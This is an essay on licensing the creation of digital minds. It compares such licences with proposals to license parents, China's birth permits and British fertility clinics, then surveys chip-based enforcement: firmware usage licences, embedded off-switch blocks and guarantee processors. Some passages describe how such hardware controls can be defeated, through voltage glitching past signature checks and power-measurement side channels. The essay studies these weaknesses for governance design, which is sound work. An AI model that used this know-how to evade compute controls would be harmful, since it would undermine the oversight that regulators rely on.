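# Enforcing Licences to Create Digital Minds Through Control of Computing Hardware

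## What a creation licence is and how it could be enforced

A creation licence is official permission that a creator must obtain before creating a digital mind. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and matters morally for its own sake, as a child or a dog does. The creator is whoever causes the mind to run, which could be a person, a company, a state or another digital mind. No country issues such licences. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) knew of no government or international body that had even a plan for the arrival of digital minds.

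The idea resembles an older proposal in philosophy, that people should need a licence to raise children. One of the hardest objections to that proposal concerns enforcement. The police can take the car of someone who drives without a licence, but if someone has a child without one, the state's only options seem to be forced contraception, forced abortion or removing the child. Enforcement might be different for digital minds, because nobody can run one without computing hardware, which companies make, sell or rent out.

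The best-known case for licensing parents is *Licensing Parents*, by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette (1980). He observes that the activities societies already license, such as driving, medicine and law, can harm other people and take competence to do safely. He argues that any activity with both features is a candidate for regulation, and that if a moderately reliable test of competence also exists, the state ought, all things considered, to require a licence. In his view, raising children has both features, and the test need not be perfect, since driving tests are not. More error is tolerable when the possible harm is graver and the burden on people who fail is lighter. LaFollette wants to exclude only very bad parents, those who will abuse or neglect a child, and he points out that states already screen people who want to adopt. He says little about enforcement beyond expressing confidence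 that society could find a reasonable procedure.

### Digital minds, and whether there will be any

Writers define digital minds differently. The philosopher Bradford Saad, in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, counts AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake because of their mental capacities. The survey he ran with Lucius Caviola used a narrower test, the capacity for subjective experience. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts systems that show enough outward traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, and the ability to act in an environment, learn, and think flexibly. He scores each trait from 1 to 3 and squares the total, so a system with 10 points counts as about twice as "minded" as one with 7. Officials could apply a checklist like that, unlike a definition based on experience. But as Shiller acknowledges, it measures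 only outward traits, so a system could score well without having any inner life.

People disagree about whether any digital minds exist today. Shiller calls them largely hypothetical for now. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, and want developers to choose designs with minimal capacity for consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, are less sure. They think many popular criteria for consciousness and moral status allow that some existing systems have a little of both.

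Caviola and Saad collected the fullest set of forecasts about digital minds in February and March 2025. They questioned 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no particular expertise. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median chance of this happening was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures cover only minds with roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed, so they would presumably be higher if simpler minds were included.

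Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds important, and the differences between groups lend some support to that warning. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and 15% among the forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters, too few for the second figure to be reliable. Respondents were also divided on whether digital minds would be created deliberately or as a by-product of other work. Accidental creation would be a problem for any licensing scheme, because a company that does not know it is making a mind will not apply for permission.

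### Three acts that might create a mind

A developer *trains* a model by running large amounts of data through a network and adjusting the network's numbers until it behaves as wanted. The result is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. The file does nothing until someone loads it into suitable software on a computer. Each running copy is an *instance*, and starting one takes a tiny fraction of the processing power (the "compute") that training takes. It should also be possible to *copy a running mind* by saving the complete state of an instance, including its memories, and starting a second instance from that state, after which the two would diverge.

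Bostrom and Shulman use "AI creators" for both the original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist, and they hold both responsible for the welfare of what they create. It is much less clear which of these acts brings someone new into existence. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, consider whether training resembles brainwashing or a child's education. They note that neither comparison quite fits, because there would be no system without training, so training is not simply something done to an existing mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Their later *Propositions* holds that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, running a second copy of a suffering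 mind doubles the suffering, whether or not the copy is a new person.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out the candidates for what counts as an individual in language models, the systems behind chatbots. If the individual were the model itself, a single licence at the training stage would cover everything that followed. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this view, partly because a model stays the same while its instances change during a conversation. The individual is also hard to identify with a piece of hardware, because no one machine corresponds to one conversation. The remaining candidates are the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computation takes place, and the "thread", which joins instances into one individual when one takes over a conversation from another, as happens when a service switches from its standard model to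 a slower reasoning model halfway through. Chalmers prefers the thread view, while *Where is the Mind?* argues for moving towards the virtual instance.

This literature does not discuss the consequences for licensing, but if every conversation starts a mind, no authority could consider each one separately. Shiller imagines one model on one cluster of chips supporting a hundred different virtual friends. A workable licence would have to cover a class of minds, allowing a set number of instances of a given model to run on given hardware under stated conditions.

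### Why creation might need permission

Much of the case for regulation rests on how quickly digital minds could multiply. Human populations take generations to multiply, while software can be copied exactly and almost instantly if hardware is available. Shulman and Bostrom expect manufacturers to keep building hardware for as long as the minds running on it earn back its cost. If the number of minds doubled every day, one mind would become more than a billion after thirty days, given enough chips.

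If a state pays every mind a basic income that exceeds the cost of running a digital mind, each copy brings in more than it costs. Whoever controls the copying then has a reason to continue until the money or the chips run out. A rising human birth rate could also strain a welfare system, but slowly enough for parliaments to react. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run. They add in their 2020 paper that competition from cheap digital workers could push wages below what a human can live on, so more people would need support while the number of claimants was already growing rapidly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes a similar problem with elections, where one vote per instance would favour whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

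Bostrom and Shulman also worry about the new minds themselves, which may not receive the affection that protects most children. A firm or state that creates minds for profit or power has no parental instinct, and it might mistreat them or build them in a way that makes their lives go badly. Even without cruelty, ordinary commercial pressure could produce huge numbers of very short lives, because an operator can delete a digital mind and replace it at once with a copy of the latest edition. LaFollette answered the objection that natural affection makes licences for biological parents unnecessary by pointing out that it plainly fails in many homes. The objection has almost no force when applied to a company running millions of instances. Saad adds that developers may not even recognise that they have made something that matters.

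Saad's argument about numbers departs furthest from LaFollette's version of licensing. If the law protects digital minds from abuse, the state needs the capacity to enforce it, such as inspectors and courts. Digital minds will be cheap to copy but not necessarily cheap to protect, so beyond some number the state could no longer protect those that already exist. LaFollette would license everyone who passes a test of competence. If Saad is right, an authority might have to refuse a competent and kind creator because the state could not protect any more minds, which implies a quota on each licence. A shortage of chips probably would not keep numbers low enough to make quotas unnecessary. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, within a very wide margin of error, and considers compute unlikely to be a hard limit.

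LaFollette's conditions about harm and competence carry over easily to digital minds, but his requirement of a reliable test is harder to meet. His test has to judge only the parent, whereas here the authority must also judge whether the product is a mind at all. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, finds no adequate test of that kind for language models and doubts that a definitive one will ever exist. LaFollette's sliding scale helps a little, since it tolerates weak tests where the potential harm is grave and the restriction light, but a restriction that covered most of the AI industry would not be light.

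### Between free creation and a ban

At present anyone may try to create a digital mind. A slightly stricter approach would rely on voluntary commitments. Butlin and Lappas propose public principles for research organisations and deliberately leave legal requirements aside. At the strictest end, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

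Birch's licence falls between them and is the closest published proposal to a creation licence. It would apply to companies that try to create systems with a credible claim to sentience, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice. Birch suggests the code might require a written rationale for the work, review by an independent panel, immediate publication of any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals, and openness about how many such systems the company produces and of what type. His model is the licensing of animal research in Britain, where panel members see the details in confidence. The licence would cover a company's work, without requiring permission for each new mind.

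Birch admits that he cannot settle the scope of licensing. A scope based on current theories of consciousness would include some very simple programs but exclude large language models, while a wider one would include nearly all AI research. Birch leans towards the wider scope, arguing that signing a code of practice burdens an industry far less than stopping work. That argument weakens as the licence gets stricter, and a licence that could be enforced by switching off a company's computers is much stricter than a code of practice.

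The nearest alternative is what Saad calls provisional prevention in *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*. Governments would stop the creation of digital minds, but only while certain conditions hold. Saad's reasons for prevention could all fade, since people may come to care about digital minds, scientists may learn what is good for them, and governments may become able to protect them. He lists candidate conditions for lifting the ban without choosing between them, including a fall in the risk of mass suffering, tools for monitoring a system's welfare, expert agreement on which systems are minds, and institutions to look after those minds. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad gave some support to a related idea, a moratorium until 2040. Told to ignore feasibility and enforcement, they gave it a median rating of 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good),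 and only 8 of 65 thought it bad.

A temporary ban on creating digital minds is in effect a licensing system whose authority is not yet issuing licences. Both a ban and a licensing system need some way to stop a creator who goes ahead anyway.

### Where enforcement could take hold

Research on compute governance, the regulation of AI through the processing power it needs, suggests three ways to enforce a licence. A manufacturer could build AI chips that stop working after a set amount of use unless they receive a signed message from the licensing authority. A cloud provider, which rents out chips in its data centres, could check that a customer holds a creation licence before running the customer's system. Or the authority could add a digital signature, a code that only it can produce but anyone can verify, to the model weights it has approved, and computers could be set to load only signed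 weights.

Researchers developed these ideas for other purposes, and applying them to creation licences is an inference from combining their work with the philosophy. Together the three control chips, customers and files, but none of them detects a mind, so someone still has to decide which chips, customers or files indicate one. They also have a drawback, which Bostrom and Shulman accept in advance when they say that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. The remaining questions are whether controlling that hardware would spare a creation licence the objection that a parental licence faces, and how much surveillance and concentrated power it would take.

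## How human parenting licences would be enforced, and what is wrong with it

Enforcement is the last of five practical objections that LaFollette considers. Even if the state could fairly tell who would be a bad parent, it would still have to decide what to do about people who had children without a licence, and about the children. LaFollette replies that the state might not punish the parents at all. It could instead take the children and put them up for adoption. If that is the wrong method, he is confident that society can find a better one, because protecting children matters so much. He thinks critics must show that no fair method exists.

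The problem with this reply is that an aim can be important even if there is no acceptable way to achieve it. Elsewhere in the paper, LaFollette argues that refusing someone a licence is a mild restriction, because the applicant loses only one opportunity, can still vote and speak freely, and can take the test again. This is a fair description of someone who accepts the refusal, but not of someone who has a child anyway and then has the child taken away. LaFollette does not estimate how many such people there would be.

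### Sterilisation, adoption at birth and incentives

Shields (2020), in *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction*, does not reject licensing outright. He argues that a child's interest in safety from abuse outweighs an adult's interest in raising a child, even though many adults cannot fully flourish without raising one. But he thinks philosophers should judge a parental licence as they would judge a needle exchange, by what it would do in a society that already contains abuse, poverty and prejudice. The method of enforcement is therefore central, and he sees three broad possibilities.

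The state could sterilise everyone with a reversible procedure and reverse it for those who pass the test. Shields objects that this violates people's rights to bodily integrity and to procreate. It would also make prejudice among officials more harmful, since a biased examiner would decide whether someone could have children at all. Everyone would have to undergo the procedure, including the large majority who would pass. Its one advantage is that it works before a child is born, so nobody has to decide what to do with the child of an unlicensed parent.

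The state could instead take children from unlicensed parents at birth. Shields thinks this could be highly traumatic for the parents. He also expects some pregnant women to avoid doctors late in pregnancy for fear of losing the baby, which would endanger them and the child. He doubts that enough licensed adults would take in the removed children. If too few did, many of these children would grow up in institutions, and the children already there would be less likely to be adopted.

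A gentler state could offer people incentives to take the test, and encourage those who fail to give up the child voluntarily. Shields objects that the incentive would matter most to the poorest parents, who would take the test and risk being wrongly failed, while richer parents could forgo the reward and avoid the risk of losing a child.

The test's error rate therefore matters a great deal. Shields adopts a point made by two critics of licensing, Michael Wald and Michael Sandmire, that child abuse is rare enough for even a good test to fail many competent parents. The philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen, in *The Harm Principle and Parental Licensing*, guesses that a licence would rule out about 3% of parents. Suppose he is right, and a test gives the correct answer 90% of the time for good and bad parents alike. Out of 1,000 people, it would fail 27 of the 30 bad parents and 97 of the 970 good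 ones, so nearly four in five of the people who failed would be competent.

Cohen concedes that existing tests are not ready for licensing parents. LaFollette cites a short interview developed at a Nashville hospital, which classed 20% of the people interviewed as at risk. After a year, major breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common among them as in the low-risk group. The interview could be useful for deciding whom to help, but a state that used it to decide which children to remove would take one newborn in five.

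These errors would also increase the number of children who need adoptive homes. Cohen thinks that people who want to adopt could probably take in the children of unlicensed parents, and he has some reason to, since adopting an infant can take years and normally costs $40,000 to $80,000. But he assumes that the children of about 3% of parents would need homes, and in the example above more than 12% fail.

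### A licence to raise a child

Cohen designs his own proposal to keep the state out of pregnancy. It would be legal to become pregnant and give birth without a licence, but illegal to try to raise the child without one. Ideally, a parent would take the test before the birth, though Cohen would consider allowing another month or two afterwards. People who failed could take classes and try again. If a parent still had no licence, officials would remove the baby and licensed parents would adopt it. Kianpour (2023), in *The Kids Aren’t Alright*, also distinguishes rearing a child from giving birth to one, and notes that some other supporters of licensing would require a licence to procreate.

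Cohen defends removal by comparing it with current practice. Child protection agencies usually step in after a parent has abused a child, so the child suffers the abuse and then the separation, which Cohen considers traumatic however bad the home. He argues that taking a newborn would avoid both. He assumes the transfer would not traumatise the baby, since hospitals have sometimes sent newborns home with the wrong parents without traumatising them. This is weak evidence, but the adoption research he cites supports the more modest claim that children adopted at a younger age tend to have fewer problems. He accepts that some of the removed children might suffer later, when they learn why they have adoptive parents. Kianpour similarly objects to sending social workers to visit families instead, because by the time a visitor recognises a bad parent, the child has usually become attached to that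 parent.

None of this reduces the parent's loss. Cohen grants in a footnote that most women and many fathers become attached to a child before birth. He hopes that attitudes to parenthood will change until people no longer see a failed test as a punishment. Less stigma might make the loss easier to bear, but the parent would still have lost the baby. Cohen's grace period of a month or two could make the loss worse, because the parent would have more time to bond with the baby.

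A licence to raise children would also affect pregnancy. A pregnant woman who expects to fail the test may end or hide the pregnancy because she knows what will follow the birth. Cohen recognises part of the problem. He concedes that if hospitals reported births, which is the obvious way to find unlicensed parents, some women might give birth at home, at greater risk to themselves and the baby. He leaves open how the state would check, apart from hoping again that attitudes will change.

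Daniel Engster, whose argument Cohen mentions, holds that there is no good time to license parents, because licensing before, during or after pregnancy has problems of its own. The problems might be as follows. If people must have a licence before conceiving, some will still conceive without one, often by accident, and only compulsory contraception would reliably prevent this. A woman who fails the test during pregnancy can have an abortion or expect to lose the child, so the deadline itself puts pressure on her. After the birth, the state can only take the child or leave it with someone it has judged unfit. Driving licences do not raise this difficulty, because people do not acquire cars unintentionally.

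### Tax breaks and inspections

LaFollette would accept tax incentives for licensed parents and closer scrutiny of unlicensed ones by child protection services, instead of removing children from unlicensed parents, if this protected children well enough. Philosophy Break, a website for general readers, describes a similar opt-in scheme, in which licensed parents might get a tax credit or cheaper childcare and everyone else could still raise children.

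This removes the force, but also much of the protection, because a parent who ignores the test keeps the child. Shields's complaint about the poor still applies, even if no one has to give up a child, because a tax credit matters much more to a poor family than to a rich one. When a poor parent fails, the household has less to spend than its licensed neighbours, and the child the scheme is meant to protect bears some of that loss.

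Most of the protection would then have to come from the scrutiny. Hadsell (2026), in *Why (and How) States Protect Children*, outlines how this might work for all families, licensed or not. Officials could visit every year while a child is small and less often later. If there are too many families, they could pick some at random, as a tax authority does with audits. Hadsell thinks such occasional visits would not violate a family's right to privacy. Kianpour, who wants licensing to screen out severely bigoted parents, doubts that visits would reveal them, because parents can hide their views and coach young children in what to say. More frequent visits might find more, but Shields warns that very heavy surveillance would damage the intimacy that makes families valuable. Engster would rather give parents paid leave, public childcare and subsidies.

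Hadsell argues that there are probably no good objections in principle to licensing parents. He points out that the state already creates every legal tie between parent and child, though few people notice, and he thinks the state shares the blame when it gives a baby to someone plainly unfit. He allows that practical objections might always be decisive. He does not choose between forced separation and lost tax breaks as ways of enforcing a licence. If he is right, much of the case against parental licensing depends on how it can be enforced, and a licence for some other kind of creation might avoid those objections if it could be enforced better.

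### China's birth permits

No country tests all parents for competence, but for more than thirty years couples in China needed official permission to have a child. The permits rationed births and had nothing to do with fitness to raise children. So they resemble LaFollette's proposal less than they resemble a creation licence with a quota, which Saad's argument about numbers seems to require.

From 1980 the Chinese government limited most urban couples to one child, and it later allowed many rural couples a second. Local family planning officials issued birth permits and enforced them. They put women who already had a child on long-term contraception, usually an intrauterine device, pressed women who were pregnant without a permit to have abortions, and fined families for unauthorised births. Enforcement through medical procedures peaked in 1983, when a national campaign called for an intrauterine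 device after one child, the sterilisation of one partner after two, and the abortion of unauthorised pregnancies. Health Ministry figures for that year record 20.7 million sterilisations, 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices and 14.4 million abortions, but not how many of these people consented.

Fines became more important later. Under a national law that took effect in 2002, the standard penalty was the social maintenance fee, which provinces often set at several times the local annual income. Twenty-four provinces collected about 20 billion yuan in 2012. In principle a family could now pay and keep the child, and rich families did. The film director Zhang Yimou paid about 7.5 million yuan in 2014.

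Poorer families who could not pay the fines could face bodily force as well. In June 2012 officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy, after her family failed to pay 40,000 yuan. The city government later apologised. According to Chinese press reports in 2011, officials in one county in Hunan had taken babies from families over unpaid fines and passed them to an orphanage, which sent some of them abroad for adoption. The law prescribed neither forced abortion nor the removal of babies. But local officials' careers depended on meeting birth targets, and an abortion, unlike an unpaid fine, helped them do that.

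The children suffered too. Many parents could not register an unauthorised child until they had paid the fee, and people in China need registration for schooling and health care. The 2010 census found about 13 million unregistered people, many of them unauthorised children. Around the start of 2016, the government ordered local officials to register all of them, and it abolished the fee in 2021.

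### Five different wrongs

Forced contraception, forced abortion and the removal of children involve at least five different wrongs, some of which can occur without the others, although all three practices tend to provoke the same horror.

1. Someone intrudes into a person's body without free consent, as in forced sterilisation or abortion.
2. The state breaks the bond between a parent and a child.
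3. The child suffers, whether from the separation, from life in an institution or from the lack of legal status.
4. Officials use the licence against groups they look down on.
5. People put themselves or their children in danger to escape detection.

Sterilising someone who has no children intrudes into their body but breaks no existing bond, whereas taking a newborn breaks a bond without, at least in theory, intruding into the parent's body. If Cohen is right about newborns, the removal might not harm the child much, provided that the child goes to a good home, even though it breaks the parent's bond.

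On discrimination, LaFollette argued that officials are no more likely to abuse a parenting test than a driving test, and that rejected applicants could appeal or retake the test with a different examiner. The historical record counts against him, because driving examiners have no history comparable to the child removals that Shields cites. Australian agencies and missions took Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools to assimilate them, and babies were taken from unmarried mothers in Ireland and Britain. These policies removed children without operating on the parents, so prejudiced officials could misuse a licence even if it didn't interfere with anyone's body.

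The problem of evasion is less closely tied to the body. Hiding a pregnancy is dangerous largely because it means going without medical care. But people try to evade most prohibitions, and what they do in secret goes uninspected, so a ban on something other than pregnancy could also lead people to do dangerous things in secret, though the dangers would be different.

### Fertility clinics

Fertility treatment helps to show which of the five wrongs depend on the body, because people who need it cannot make a child without a clinic, and the state can control the clinic.

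Britain has done this since the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. Creating an embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the regulator, licenses and inspects clinics. Patients need no licence, but before treating a woman, a clinic must take account of the welfare of any child who may result, including the child's need for supportive parenting, and of any other child the birth may affect. Under the regulator's guidance, staff look for warning signs such as past convictions for harming children, violence at home or drug abuse, and they should offer treatment unless they find a risk of significant harm or neglect. A clinic that ignores these duties risks losing its licence. A clinic can turn a patient away without anyone operating on her or taking a child from her.

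In *Licensing Parents in International Contract Pregnancies*, Botterell and McLeod (2016) explain that the state can feasibly license people who adopt or use assisted reproduction, because they need help from others and the state can make a licence a condition of that help. It can hardly enforce a licence requirement on people who conceive through sex, who don't need such help. The paper is about surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else. The Hague convention on adoption between countries already requires officials to check that prospective parents are suitable, and Botterell and McLeod argue that any similar convention on surrogacy should require this check for at least some prospective parents.

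Natalie Gamble, a British solicitor whose firm helps people have children through surrogacy, opposes such checks. She argues that they are unfair because fertile couples face none, that they interfere with the right to procreate, and that people who use surrogates are no more likely than anyone else to harm children. Botterell and McLeod reply that surrogacy can resemble adoption as well as ordinary reproduction, so fairness might equally demand the checks. They add that people who commission a pregnancy using both a donated egg and donated sperm will have no biological tie to the child. These people are not reproducing, so a right to reproduce cannot exempt them. Botterell and McLeod conclude that these people, at least, should need a licence for as long as adoptive parents do.

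A rule that is easy to enforce can still be unjust. By acting on the supplier of fertility treatment, the state can avoid intruding into anyone's body, but the people it refuses still lose a freedom. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen (2012), in *Burying Best Interests of the Resulting Child*, argues that stopping unmarried, gay or older people from buying fertility treatment with their own money infringes their liberty as much as stopping them from conceiving through sex. He suspects that people who disagree are confusing a ban on selling treatment, which takes away a freedom, with a refusal to fund it, which only withholds help. He leaves open how strong the right to assisted reproduction is, but argues that the state needs a real justification for infringing it.

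Glenn Cohen also denies that the interests of the future child can usually supply the justification. If a clinic turns a couple away, the child they would have had never exists, so the refusal does that child no good unless its life would have been so bad that it was not worth living. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Andrew Cohen's licence to raise children avoids it, because the baby already exists and adoption may improve its life. A licence to create digital minds would face it. An authority that refused permission could claim to have helped the digital mind only if that mind's life would have been worse than no life at all. If a decent life was likely, the refusal would need another justification, such as Saad's concern that the state could no longer protect the minds that already exist.

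Discrimination is still a problem when clinics do the enforcing. Until Parliament changed the wording in 2008, British clinics had to consider a child's need for a father, which counted against single women and lesbian couples. In 2005 a committee of MPs wanted to abolish the welfare check in its existing form, partly because they thought it discriminated against infertile people and some sexual minorities. They proposed replacing it with a minimum threshold, a risk of significant harm that nobody could prevent. Patients can also still evade the check by travelling to a country with looser rules, or by inseminating themselves at home with sperm that no clinic has screened. This is probably less dangerous than concealing a birth.

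Of the five wrongs, only bodily intrusion depends on enforcement acting on a body. Clinic licensing also avoids separating parents from children, because a clinic refuses before there is a child to take away. Timing would matter in the same way for digital minds. An authority that can stop a creator before the mind runs is in the same position as the clinic's regulator, but once an unlicensed mind is running, the problem is much more like that of removing a newborn.

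### Do AI developers have reproductive rights?

A clinic's patient can appeal to a right that many people think important. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, give reasons to doubt that an AI company can. They imagine a company called OpenMind that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind tests her harshly to make her safe, alters her goals and memories, and then sells her labour. Bradley and Saad argue that the company wronged Emma by creating her this way. Licensing is not their subject, but two of the contrasts they draw with human parents bear on it.

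One contrast is that having and raising children is an important part of a worthwhile life for many people, whereas a company has no life that can go well or badly, so creating Emma can't benefit OpenMind in this way. The other concerns autonomy, a person's freedom to run their own life. Liberals often defend reproductive choice on this basis. But OpenMind admits that creating Emma is a danger to humanity, and that guarding against it would partly mean restricting Emma's own freedom to procreate. Bradley and Saad conclude that autonomy does not support the company's freedom to create her.

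The argument from autonomy depends on the mind being dangerous, so it would not apply to a developer that made a harmless mind that could not copy itself, whereas the argument from welfare covers any company, whatever it makes. Companies consist of people, and creating a digital mind might be the great achievement of an engineer's life, but the engineer's interest is in research or a career, and states already license many careers. Botterell and McLeod remark that fertility doctors are essential to a successful treatment, yet nobody would say that the doctors are the ones reproducing, and the same reasoning fits the engineer well.

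An earlier paper of theirs, *Can a Right to Reproduce Justify the Status Quo on Parental Licensing?*, separates three easily confused rights: to reproduce, to become a parent, and to control one's own body. They doubt that people have a right to reproduce but accept the other two. An AI company seems to have none of the three. It has no body or biological offspring, and selling a mind as a product does not make it a parent.

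A person who wanted to raise a digital child would have a better claim. Kianpour describes the philosopher S. Matthew Liao's view that raising one's own biological child is so valuable because the parent creates a new life, which has its own rights and carries the parent's genes, and can watch and shape its growth. A digital child could meet all of these conditions except the one about genes, and Botterell and McLeod think people attach too much importance to genes. So someone who ran a single digital mind at home to love and raise it might appeal to the right to become a parent.

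That claim has limits. If digital minds in need of a home already existed, she could perhaps become a parent by adopting one, without creating anyone. And if Shields is right that even the parents of human children must give way to a child's interest in being safe from abuse, her claim would not exempt her from licensing. But the claim would still give the licensing authority a reason to treat her differently from a company that wants a million workers.

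Digital minds that want to create others may have the strongest claim. A mind that copies itself is reproducing more literally than the company that built it, and control over one's own body may have a digital counterpart. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind gives Emma a strong aversion to copying herself, and they count such manipulation of her goals among the wrongs she suffers. Enforcing creation licences by altering digital minds so that they could not or would not copy themselves would be close to forced sterilisation. Refusing to supply the chips for a second copy would be much more like a clinic turning a patient away.

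## Licences built into AI chips

Britain can regulate fertility treatment through clinics because patients need a clinic to get it. Creators of digital minds likewise need computing hardware, so a state could gain similar control if manufacturers built AI chips that work only under a usage licence. The licence is a signed message that permits a chip to do a set amount of work. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the authority and can receive the message by any route. They developed the idea to disable smuggled chips and prevent dangerous training runs.

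### How a chip checks its licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version. It needs only an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's basic functions. The authority signs licences with a secret key. The firmware contains the matching public key, which lets the chip verify a signature but not produce one.

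Each usage licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock).

1. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a usage licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the allowance is a sensible figure, that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, and that the signature is genuine.
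3. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.
4. If it finds one, it records the licence number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The identity number prevents an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one licence, and the licence number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The owner might try to install firmware that skips these checks, but many chips already start only if the manufacturer has signed the firmware, and reject versions older than a stored minimum.

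The authority can stop a chip without sending it a signal by issuing no more licences, because the chip stops when its allowance runs out. The size of the allowance therefore determines how quickly enforcement works. If each licence lasts a month, someone caught running an unlicensed mind could continue for up to a month, or longer with a stock of unused licences. Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before the authority issues more.

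Giving each licence a short allowance would make enforcement faster, but in this design the chip may not have room to record many licences. The safest place for the record is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 60 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip with a working life of five years could accept one licence a month.

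The chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Whether the chip stops or slows would matter a great deal to any mind running on it.

### Three designs

The firmware scheme was attractive because it seemed quick to introduce. In 2024 Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already had the security features the scheme needed, and that an update could add the scheme to chips already in use.

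Licences built into AI chips are vulnerable because they depend entirely on a few checks in one place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack, in which someone installs altered firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment when it checks the manufacturer's signature. On an unprotected chip, the altered firmware can pass the check. The manufacturer could also weaken enforcement by mistake. If it ever signs a flawed firmware version, owners can keep using that version on any chip they have not updated.

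*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) aims to remove the single point of failure by scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse it. The block checks the licence itself and adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When the allowance runs out, the block disables the function it controls, and the chip's results become useless.

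A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie's design would therefore still work if many blocks were disabled, whereas an attacker usually needs to find only one gap in a security system.

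Ansari doubts that the blocks can stay so small. Attackers can learn about a circuit by measuring its power consumption, or make it fail with a voltage pulse, and experience with payment cards suggests that protection against such attacks takes extra space. This may not be a serious problem, since blocks four times as large would still occupy only 2% of an H100. A bigger drawback is that the blocks must be built into the chip, so no update could add them to existing hardware.

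The third design, which Petrie and Aarne call FlexHEG, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", puts a separate *guarantee processor* beside the AI chip. This processor monitors the chip's work and checks it against rules that the parties in charge can update. A secure enclosure surrounds both. Depending on the version, the enclosure either shows evidence of tampering or permanently disables the chip when someone tries to break in. In the strongest version, the chip's data has to pass through the guarantee processor, so the processor can enforce the rules even if nobody trusts the chip.

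One protected box is easier to defend than thousands of exposed circuits, as Ansari observes, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. Petrie and Aarne consider a 1–2% increase in cost tolerable normally, and perhaps 5% if regulations required the system.

The firmware scheme and the security blocks only meter how much work a chip does, while a guarantee processor could also examine what the work is. For licensing the creation of digital minds, this is the most important difference between the three designs, and it makes the guarantee processor the best starting point, though it is also the most complicated to build.

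### How far along the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-level scale: "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible but has no working prototype) and "speculative". The most relevant ratings follow.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Licences for large training runs, enforced through reporting | Currently deployable |
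| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| A registry of AI chips | Near-term |
| Attestation using existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Attestation that can withstand attack by a state | Requires R&D |
| Metering computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
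| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

Nearly all the parts that would make a usage licence effective are in the third group. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for FlexHEG built into the chip is similar, at 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in the most advanced AI development.

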